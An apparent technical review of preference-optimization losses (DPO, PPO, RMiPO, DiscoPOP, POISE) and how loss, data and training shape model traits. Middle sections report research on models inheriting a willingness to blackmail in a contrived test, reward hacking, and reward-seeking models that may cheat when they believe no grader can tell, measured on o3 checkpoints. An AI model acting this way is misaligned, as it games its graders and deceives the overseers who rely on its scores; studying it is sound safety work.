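Most comparisons of losses measure helpfulness or accuracy, and their average scores can hide large changes in safety. Ivison and colleagues included two safety benchmarks, one that tests for toxic text and one that tests whether the model responds suitably to prompts that are harmful or only look harmful. With DPO, the safety score ranged from 93.1 after training on Anthropic's dialogues to 58.1 after training on Chatbot Arena votes from 2024. The SFT model scored 91.8.

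Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena volunteers generally preferred more toxic responses. If so, DPO worked as intended and trained the model to produce what they liked. A different loss that fitted the same votes equally well would have the same problem.

They also compared DPO with PPO on five datasets. The table gives the results for safety and for truthfulness, which they measured by whether the model avoids repeating common misconceptions.

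| Preference data | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO | Truthfulness, DPO | Truthfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 67.3 | 79.4 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 93.4 | 92.8 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

PPO's safety score was 2.3 points higher on average, but that lead comes from Chatbot Arena. On the other four datasets, PPO averaged 0.2 points lower. PPO was also less truthful on four of the five datasets, including Nectar, a large set of AI-written responses, where it scored 8 points lower. Its overall average was still higher on every dataset, so a developer who read only those averages would miss the loss of truthfulness.

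Changing only the loss can affect safety more than it affects chat or maths ability. In several comparisons of chat and maths ability, models trained with IPO and DPO score within a point or two of each other. But in Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiments, attacks succeeded more than five times as often after IPO as after DPO, although the default settings may explain some of the gap. The data also matter. DPO made models refuse fewer harmful requests, but filtering out pairs of similar responses prevented this.

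The f-DPO experiments showed that output diversity also depends on the objective. Two losses may therefore produce models with similar win rates that differ in safety or diversity, and most comparisons don't measure either.

Developers can't always remove an unwanted trait by deleting the examples that seem to cause it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini had after SFT alone and that other models lacked. The traits included confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test.

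For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed both traits, while dropping the prompts from the training data did not. The traits seem to come largely from the model that wrote the responses (the teacher), and a filter for bad content can miss this influence. The experiment used SFT, so it doesn't show that preference pairs pass on traits the same way. Still, many preference datasets contain responses from other models, and comparing losses on one such dataset can't detect what the teachers contributed.

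### Reward-seeking

Ordinary test scores may not show why a model behaves well. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader (whatever scores its output, such as a reward model or a program that checks answers) would reward, and acts accordingly.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through actions its developers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a simulated boat that hacks its reward by spinning in circles to collect points but has no concept of a grader. A coding model might instead notice that it could pass the tests by hard-coding the answers, but refrain because a grader would probably catch it. That model is reward-seeking without reward hacking, and it may cheat once it believes nobody can tell.

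A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can behave identically during training, so *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests for the difference by changing what a model believes about its grader.

1. They wrote two sets of synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that values honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.
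2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour. The more closely it followed the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model was.

If the prompt had stated the grader's preference, the model might not have believed it, or might have recognised a test and acted on what it thought the testers wanted.

The models were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish the work only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

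| Checkpoint | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain why the gap grew. After training on the documents, both versions of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty make any model more honest, so the difference between the two versions matters more than either percentage.

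A similar trend appeared in 14 coding evaluations, where the documents described style preferences, such as using double quotes. As training went on, the model more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents contrasted two authorities that weren't graders. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, and not just to whatever it had read.

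The same test on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, showed how much the choice of rewarded behaviour can matter. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

None of these experiments compares losses. The o3 checkpoints come from a single run, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effects of the environments and the amount of training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, and did not reproduce the o3 finding.

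This makes it harder to accept Meinke's statement that models have become "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The two models had different developers and training, and any of several differences could explain the result. Olmo 3 at least suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't always make models reward-seeking.

### How a trait can spread without a direct reward

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A developer who knows which pressure favours a harmful trait could remove that pressure instead of training against the trait after it appears.

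*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same question with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. For a single prompt, let t(y) measure how strongly a response y shows a trait, and let w(y) be the response's probability after training divided by its probability before.

1. The average of t after training equals the average of w · t over responses from the old policy, because w converts old probabilities into new ones.
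2. The average of w over the old policy's responses is 1, since the new probabilities must add up to one.
3. Subtracting the old average of t therefore leaves the covariance of w and t, so a trait spreads if the responses that show it gain probability on average.

Suppose 10% of a model's responses mention the grader, and training makes those responses twice as likely on average. Their share rises to 20%. This can happen even if the reward function ignores mentions of the grader, as long as they are more common in responses that earn high rewards for other reasons.

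*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses GRPO to train a small artificial policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depends on the action's quality, not on whether it has a given trait. With the same reward function, the trait spreads when it is positively correlated with quality and declines when it is negatively correlated. Data and environments therefore matter partly because they determine which traits accompany high rewards.

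The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea to make predictions from measurements of the SFT model, before reinforcement learning begins. Its equation combines how common a behaviour already is with the behaviour's selective advantage, the number of standard deviations by which its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. A constant that the developers fitted to a single run sets the speed of learning.

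In the simplest version of such a model, the log-odds of a behaviour change by a fixed amount with each training batch. If they rise by 0.1 per batch, a behaviour found in 1% of responses reaches 50% after 46 batches, and one found in 0.01% takes 92. Using SFT to make the behaviour a hundred times rarer would then only double the time it takes to reach 50%, while changing the reward could make it decline instead. The Beam developers report that their equation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

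### Does varied training help?

When a model learns the wrong lesson, developers often respond by making its training more varied. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning may have the side effect of making reward-seeking more likely, because that strategy can work across many environments.

A simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose each training step in an environment raises the log-odds of a local trick by 1 in that environment only, and the log-odds of a general strategy by 0.3 in every environment. After 100 steps in one environment, the trick has gained 100 and the strategy 30. If a developer instead spreads the 100 steps evenly over ten environments, each environment's trick gains only 10, while the strategy still gains 30. With these numbers, the strategy gains more than each trick when there are four or more environments.

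*Physics of RL* presents a more detailed toy model, in which each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward (reward-seeking) or doesn't. Each approach has its own skill level, which improves with use and can carry over to other environments. Reward-seeking becomes more common wherever it currently earns more reward than the other approach.

In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with an advantage and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if they start level and reward-seeking improves faster. Adding environments has the same effect as making the skills that transfer easier to learn. In simulations where reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills, it became more common as the number of environments grew. Enough environments could overcome even a very low starting rate.

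The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The toy model assumes that improving a local skill doesn't help a reward-seeking model do the same task, which the post calls unrealistic. One reader objected that the model ignores how hard each skill is to learn. Another suggested that motives specific to one kind of task might make the best strategies for that task easier to find. Nobody has yet measured how well reward-seeking transfers in a large training run. The o3 experiment didn't vary the number of environments, so it can't test the prediction.

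Varied training should favour strategies that work in many environments over local tricks. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, but so are arithmetic and doing what the user wants. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over doing what the user wants mainly where graders reward something their developers did not intend. Environments with accurate graders give it no such advantage, but Højmark and colleagues warn that adding them may not remove reward-seeking, because a competent reward-seeker scores just as well there.

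The loss still matters because it affects how strongly high rewards change the policy. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses show some trait and always earn a reward of 0.6. The other half lack the trait and earn 0 or 1 equally often. Under the RLHF objective with β = 2, the best policy makes the trait slightly more common, at 50.5%. With β = 0.1, only 3.5% of responses show it, because the responses with a reward of 1 now dominate. The prompts, responses and rewards are the same in both cases, but the trait becomes more common with one β and less common with the other.

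## How should researchers decide which new methods deserve attention?

Dozens of new preference objectives appear each year, and nobody can test them all. Researchers usually choose which to try by looking at citations, benchmark gains, support in training libraries and use in released models. These signals are easy to observe, but they are weak evidence that an objective changes what a model learns.

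Even methods that fail accumulate citations, because later papers use them as baselines. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with ten earlier ones and cites all ten. Adding a method to a library takes little work. Li's codebase covers 51 algorithms, and adding another requires only a new loss function. Benchmark gains can come from uneven tuning or chance.

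### What laboratories use

Use in a released model seems like stronger evidence, because a laboratory has relied on the method for a product. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert lists the preference objectives used to train several open models from 2025.

| Model | Released | Preference objective |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | July 2025 | DPO |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | DPO |
| LFM2 (Liquid AI) | November 2025 | Length-normalised DPO, followed by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
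| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | December 2025 | DPO combined with Binary Classifier Optimization, which judges each response separately |

Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 were earlier trained with DPO or a variant of it. IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO are not on the 2025 list, but length normalisation remained in use. It also helped most when Zhao and colleagues added components to DPO one at a time.

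The list gives the method each laboratory chose but omits the alternatives it tested. If a team picks DPO because it is simple and well supported, that choice provides no evidence about losses the team never ran. Lambert thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have enough engineers to use methods that can achieve better results. So DPO's limited role at the frontier doesn't mean that a better offline loss has replaced it.

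The developers of these models did experiment with data. Tülu 3's team found that some of the responses should come from the model being trained. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams instead used what Lambert calls Delta Learning, in which the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than which models wrote them. Both teams independently decided to take chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version.

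### Four positions on what to try

Li advises practitioners to keep plain DPO and focus on data, scale or the choice between offline and online training. The best argument for this is that tuning a new loss takes time away from improving the preference pairs, and a typical change of dataset affects scores more than a typical change of algorithm.

But Li's results also show where the advice stops applying. Among online methods, a version of GRPO that works token by token scored 32.5% on grade-school maths with the smallest model, while one that works on whole responses scored 19.9%, barely above the untrained model. Both used the same learning rate, so tuning may explain part of the gap, but the gap is far too large to ignore. Li also recommends SimPO over DPO for models of 7 billion parameters or more trained with LoRA, although SimPO's lead came from a single run and depended on the scoring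 rule.

Researchers could also ignore a new loss until somebody has tested it in a shared framework, where every method uses the same data pipeline and evaluation. Cost is no longer a good reason to skip this test. Li's roughly 240 runs used about 235 GPU-hours and cost $705, or about $3 each. At that price, trying 27 settings of a new loss with three seeds each would cost about $240. The drawback is that every method tested in a shared framework is exposed to the same mistakes, such as Li's seed bug and the use of one β for every loss.

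Theorists prefer to start from a derivation. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) begins with the average reward of a model's responses, which depends only on each response's probability and reward. It classifies GRPO and its descendants by which of the two they change and what failure the change addresses. Richardson and colleagues order offline losses by logical entailment, so a researcher can see before training whether a new loss is equivalent to an old one or places stricter requirements on the model.

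The best argument for theory is that it can reveal failures that benchmarks would miss. Azar and colleagues found DPO's problem with unanimous raters through mathematical analysis, then designed IPO to address it. But researchers can also write a derivation after finding a formula that works, and a flexible enough framework will fit any formula.

The remaining position is that researchers should explore widely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says DPO's variants are valuable because they expose "a broader design space", not because they make RLHF obsolete. If most variants fail but a few matter a great deal, it makes sense to try many, since nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. DPO itself is an example, since SLiC-HF had similar aims and came out first but never caught on.

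Researchers exploring new methods need a reliable way to recognise real improvements. Suppose 99 of 100 new losses are exactly as good as DPO, one is better by 3 points, and each score has a standard error of 1 point. The highest-scoring of the 99 will appear to beat DPO by about 2.5 points through luck alone, so the real improvement will rank first only about two times in three. Researchers who publish the first-round winner will therefore often publish a loss that is no better than DPO. Retesting the top ten would usually identify the real improvement.

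The four positions suit different people. A developer who needs a working model has little reason to look beyond DPO, at least for offline training. A researcher who studies losses needs a supply of candidates and a way to discard most of them with little effort.

### Methods that save memory or labels

A method can deserve attention even if the model learns the same thing it would from an existing method. A company that has collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can use KTO without finding a second response to each prompt. The company needs KTO to be good enough, but doesn't need it to beat DPO on paired data.

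Lower memory use is a weaker argument for a new method than it used to be. Liao and colleagues measured peak GPU memory use of 82% for DPO and about 62% for losses without a reference policy. But according to Lambert, storing the reference policy's log probabilities in advance halves DPO's peak memory. A paper that claims a memory advantage should therefore compare its method with DPO implemented this way. Removing the reference policy may still save memory in online training, where new responses keep arriving and developers can't compute their log probabilities beforehand.

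### An ordered test

The following steps go from cheap to expensive. The first four need no training runs.

1. Rewrite the loss in common notation, using β, the margin ρ and the two responses' log probabilities. Raheja and Pochhi sort methods by preference model, penalty, reference policy and type of data, which is a useful checklist for this step.
2. Look for a known special case. Set each new parameter to zero, or to a constant, and compare the gradient for a single pair with that of existing losses.
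3. Name the assumption that the method relaxes, such as the Bradley–Terry model or the need for pairs. If there isn't one, the method may still be a useful way of weighting the data.
4. Predict an observable difference other than a higher win rate. IPO, for instance, should keep a finite margin on pairs where all raters agree.
5. Tune the baseline equally, with as many settings as the new method gets and a range that doesn't end at the best value.
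6. Repeat the comparison with several seeds and model sizes.

If step 2 shows that a method is the same as an old one, it may still be useful, because it may be easier to tune or take less compute to run. But its authors need to show that advantage, not just offer a new derivation.

### Applying the test to RMiPO

Liao and colleagues published RMiPO in April 2026. It computes a separate margin for every preference pair, which is meant to save developers from having to search for a value of SimPO's margin γ. RMiPO is unrelated to Tutunov and colleagues' framework, although both use mutual information.

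**Common notation.** Let d again be the chosen response's average log probability per token minus the rejected one's. The loss is

−log σ(βd − γ(m)), where γ(m) = 0.3 + 1.3 · exp(−max(0, m))

The number m measures how much more strongly the chosen response depends on the prompt than the rejected one does. For each response, the method subtracts the log probability without the prompt from the log probability given the prompt, which gives the response's pointwise mutual information with the prompt. It then subtracts the rejected response's value from the chosen response's value to get m. γ is 1.6 when m is zero or negative and 0.78 when m = 1, and it approaches 0.3 as m grows.

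SimPO is a special case of RMiPO, because the two losses are identical when the upper and lower limits of RMiPO's margin, γ, are equal. Liao and colleagues point out that DPO also has a similar form, since the reference policy's preference between the two responses acts as a separate γ for each pair. RMiPO therefore differs from these methods in how it sets the margin.

How much this changes depends on whether the gradient passes through γ, which the pseudocode doesn't specify. The policy's own probabilities determine γ, but the derivation treats it as a constant. If the gradient doesn't pass through γ, each pair's update has the same direction as under SimPO, and only its weight, σ(γ − βd), differs. At d = 0, the weight is 0.57 with the lowest margin and 0.83 with the highest, and the ratio between the two weights never exceeds 3.7 for any d.

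If the gradient does pass through γ, training also pushes m up. For responses of 200 tokens, the SimPO part of the loss has a strength of β/200 = 0.01 per unit of log probability, while the new part has a strength of 1.3 · exp(−m) when m is positive. Just above m = 0, the new part would be 130 times stronger, so the method would mostly be maximising mutual information, which would be a new objective. The derivation suggests that Liao and colleagues intended the version in which the gradient does not pass through γ, which is a reweighted SimPO.

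RMiPO relaxes SimPO's assumption that every pair needs the same margin. It gives a larger margin to pairs whose responses fit the prompt about equally well. It measures fit by mutual information because raw log probability favours stock phrases such as "That's a great question". Suppose a specific answer has a log probability of −50 with the prompt and −80 without it, and a stock phrase has −20 with the prompt and −25 without it. The stock phrase's log probability with the prompt is higher by 30, but the specific answer has higher mutual information, at 30 compared with 5.

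This is a sensible reason to prefer one signal over the other, but it doesn't establish how the margin should respond to the signal. Liao and colleagues first write γ as proportional to m, but then choose a formula in which γ falls as m rises. Offset DPO, an earlier variant that Lambert describes, instead requires a larger margin when the preference is stronger.

Their argument for adapting γ and leaving β alone contains an error. They claim that β only rescales the updates and can't move the optimum, because it cancels when the gradient is set to zero. The β in front of the gradient does cancel, but another β remains inside σ. With γ = 0 and 80% of raters in agreement, the loss is lowest at βd = 1.39, so the best d is 0.69 at β = 2 and 1.39 at β = 1.

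If the account of stock phrases is right, RMiPO should produce fewer generic answers than SimPO, and its advantage should be largest on pairs where a generic response competes with a specific one. Liao and colleagues show one such example but don't measure the difference. In their closest test, they removed mutual information but kept the adjustable margin and its exponential curve. This lowered scores on all six of their benchmarks, by 0.4 to 1.9 points, which is some evidence that mutual information helps.

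A more direct test would compare RMiPO with a fixed margin at the same β. After training, RMiPO's margins clustered around 0.4 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1.4 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, close to the best values found by search for SimPO. Liao and colleagues present this as support for their method, but it could equally mean that RMiPO behaves like SimPO with a well-chosen fixed margin. A margin of 1.4 corresponds to m of only about 0.17, so the signal hardly distinguishes the two responses in the typical Llama pair.

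**Equal tuning.** The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SimPER is a 2025 loss with no β or margin to set. It takes the geometric mean of each response's token probabilities and subtracts the chosen response's mean from the rejected one's.

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 32.1% | 44.7% |
| SimPER | 37.8% | 48.5% |
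| RMiPO, margins from 1.0 to 1.2 | 36.9% | 47.5% |
| RMiPO, margins from 0.3 to 1.6 (standard) | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| RMiPO, margins from 0 to 2 | 38.5% | 50.4% |

The fourth row is the most informative because its margins stay between 1.0 and 1.2, which makes RMiPO almost the same as SimPO with a fixed γ of 1.1. This version still has 4.8 points of the standard version's 6.0-point lead over SimPO on Mistral and 2.8 points of its 4.4-point lead on Llama. Varying the margin therefore can't account for most of the improvement. A gradient through γ or the baselines might explain it.

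Liao and colleagues report that they tuned every baseline extensively. But their scores for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO on the Mistral base model exactly match those Meng and colleagues published in 2024, as do several scores on the other models. Fresh training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce them all. If the old scores were copied, any change in software, hardware or judge since 2024 would look like an effect of the new loss.

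The claim that RMiPO needs no tuning also has limits. Its bounds of 0.3 and 1.6 are the ends of the range that Liao and colleagues list for SimPO's hyperparameter search, and changing them moved the Llama score by up to 2.9 points. But RMiPO used the same settings on four models. If those settings also worked on an unrelated model and dataset, developers could skip the hyperparameter search, which is a good reason to use the method whatever its optimum is.

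SimPER also needs no margin, so it is the most important baseline. RMiPO leads it by 0.3 and 0.6 points on the two instruction-tuned models, trails it by 0.1 points on one base model, and ties it on the other. The results have no error bars or repeated seeds. By the earlier calculation for small gains, detecting a true lead of 0.6 points would take roughly 42,000 prompts, about 50 times as many as AlpacaEval 2 has. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which Liao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

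RMiPO is therefore worth considering for SimPO users who want to avoid a hyperparameter search, but there is little reason to treat it as a new objective. The paper would settle most of the doubt if it stated whether the gradient passes through γ and included a SimPO run in the same code, with β = 2 and the margin fixed at RMiPO's average.

### Automated search

Language models can now propose losses much faster than people can analyse them. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that gave GPT-4 the code and scores of several existing losses and asked for a new one. A program checked that the new code ran, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, scored the model on MT-Bench and returned the score to GPT-4 for the next attempt. The system tried about 100 losses, and Lu and colleagues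 named their favourite DiscoPOP.

| Loss | MT-Bench, used for the search | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Summaries, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained by Lu and colleagues | 7.888 | 12.8% | 82.8% |
| DPO, model released earlier by Hugging Face | 7.810 | 14.7% | Not run |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 11.4% | 78.7% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.9% | 76.1% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 14.8% | 81.9% |

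Two models trained with the same DPO loss differed by 0.078 on MT-Bench, nearly three times DiscoPOP's lead over DPO. DBAQL, which won the search, did worse than DPO on both other tests. DiscoPOP beat one DPO model by 2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and tied with the other. Based on the earlier calculation about 100 candidates, we would expect these results if few of them were really better than DPO.

It also helps to rewrite the discovered losses. PADLL stands for "Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss", but its formula is the DPO loss multiplied by 0.9 when ρ is zero or positive and by 0.45 when ρ is negative. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore get half the weight of pairs it ranks correctly. When 80% of raters prefer the same response, this moves the βρ that minimizes the loss from log 4 to log 8, so the policy becomes overconfident.

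DiscoPOP is stranger. It blends DPO's logistic loss with the exponential loss, switching from one to the other around ρ = 0:

(1 − σ(βρ/0.05)) · log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + σ(βρ/0.05) · e^(−βρ)

At ρ = 0, where training starts, this curve slopes upwards, so the first updates push the policy towards the rejected response. At β = 0.05, the value used throughout the search, the curve has a dip at ρ ≈ −2.4 and a peak at ρ ≈ 1.4, and a pair has to get past the peak before updates push the policy towards the chosen response again. Random variation between batches apparently carries most pairs over. At β = 0.01, the peak is at ρ ≈ 7 and the dip at ρ ≈ −12. Lu and colleagues found that a model trained with this β to write positive film reviews got stuck writing negative ones, and they suspected that a dip of this kind was the cause.

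Tang and colleagues require a loss to slope downwards at zero. Researchers applying this requirement would have ruled out DiscoPOP before any training. They would have discarded a loss that did about as well as DPO at one setting, but they would also have predicted its failure at another.

Later systems search more widely or with less compute. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) searches a family of adjustable functions on simulated robot tasks, then transfers the result to language models. *AutoPref* (2026) looks for preference losses that train neural networks to solve combinatorial problems. It checks how each candidate behaves before training, then runs only a short training trial for those that pass.

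Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, applied automated search to GRPO. Their system, POISE, records every algorithm it tries, along with the results and a written diagnosis. Gemini 3 Pro uses this record to propose the next change. The best of the 64 algorithms, counting GRPO itself, raised a weighted average of six maths benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

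Most of that gain comes from very few problems. The average gives extra weight to two AIME competitions of 30 problems each, where a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds. The best variant solved six more of these 60 problems than GRPO did, which accounts for 4.0 of the 4.6 points gained. The system also used this average to choose which algorithms to develop further, and picking the best of many candidates this way biases the winner's score upward.

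One of the two mechanisms that Xia and colleagues highlight, "analytic-variance scaling", is the same as GRPO apart from a minimum value that prevents division by a tiny number. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. The new mechanism divides by the square root of the average squared reward minus the squared average reward. These two formulas always give the same number, such as 0.33 when one response in eight is right.

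The variant that introduced it still scored 3.1 points above GRPO, but that variant also had a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a lower entropy coefficient. The gain must therefore come from these changes, the minimum value or chance. Xia and colleagues say that readers should attribute the result to the whole set of changes. But an automated system that can't recognise an identity will record it as a discovery and build on it.

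A program could catch such cases before training. It could evaluate a proposed loss and every known loss on the same random inputs, and flag any known loss whose gradients match the proposed one's up to a constant factor. It could also check the slope at zero and whether adding a constant to both log probabilities changes the loss. These checks take almost no compute compared with a training run.

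### When papers outnumber reviewers

If AI can write a loss function, train a model with it and draft the paper, reviewers will receive many more papers that look competent. Some authors may not fully understand what they have submitted, and reviewers will have less time per paper to notice.

A conference could ask authors to explain their work, for example in a short video. An author explaining analytic-variance scaling would then need to describe how it differs from a standard deviation.

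A good explanation can't confirm an experimental result. Reviewers can't check a one-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 as they would a proof, by reading it or having a computer verify it. For new losses, it would be more useful to require a formula in common notation, a list of its special cases, and code that runs in a framework the authors didn't build.
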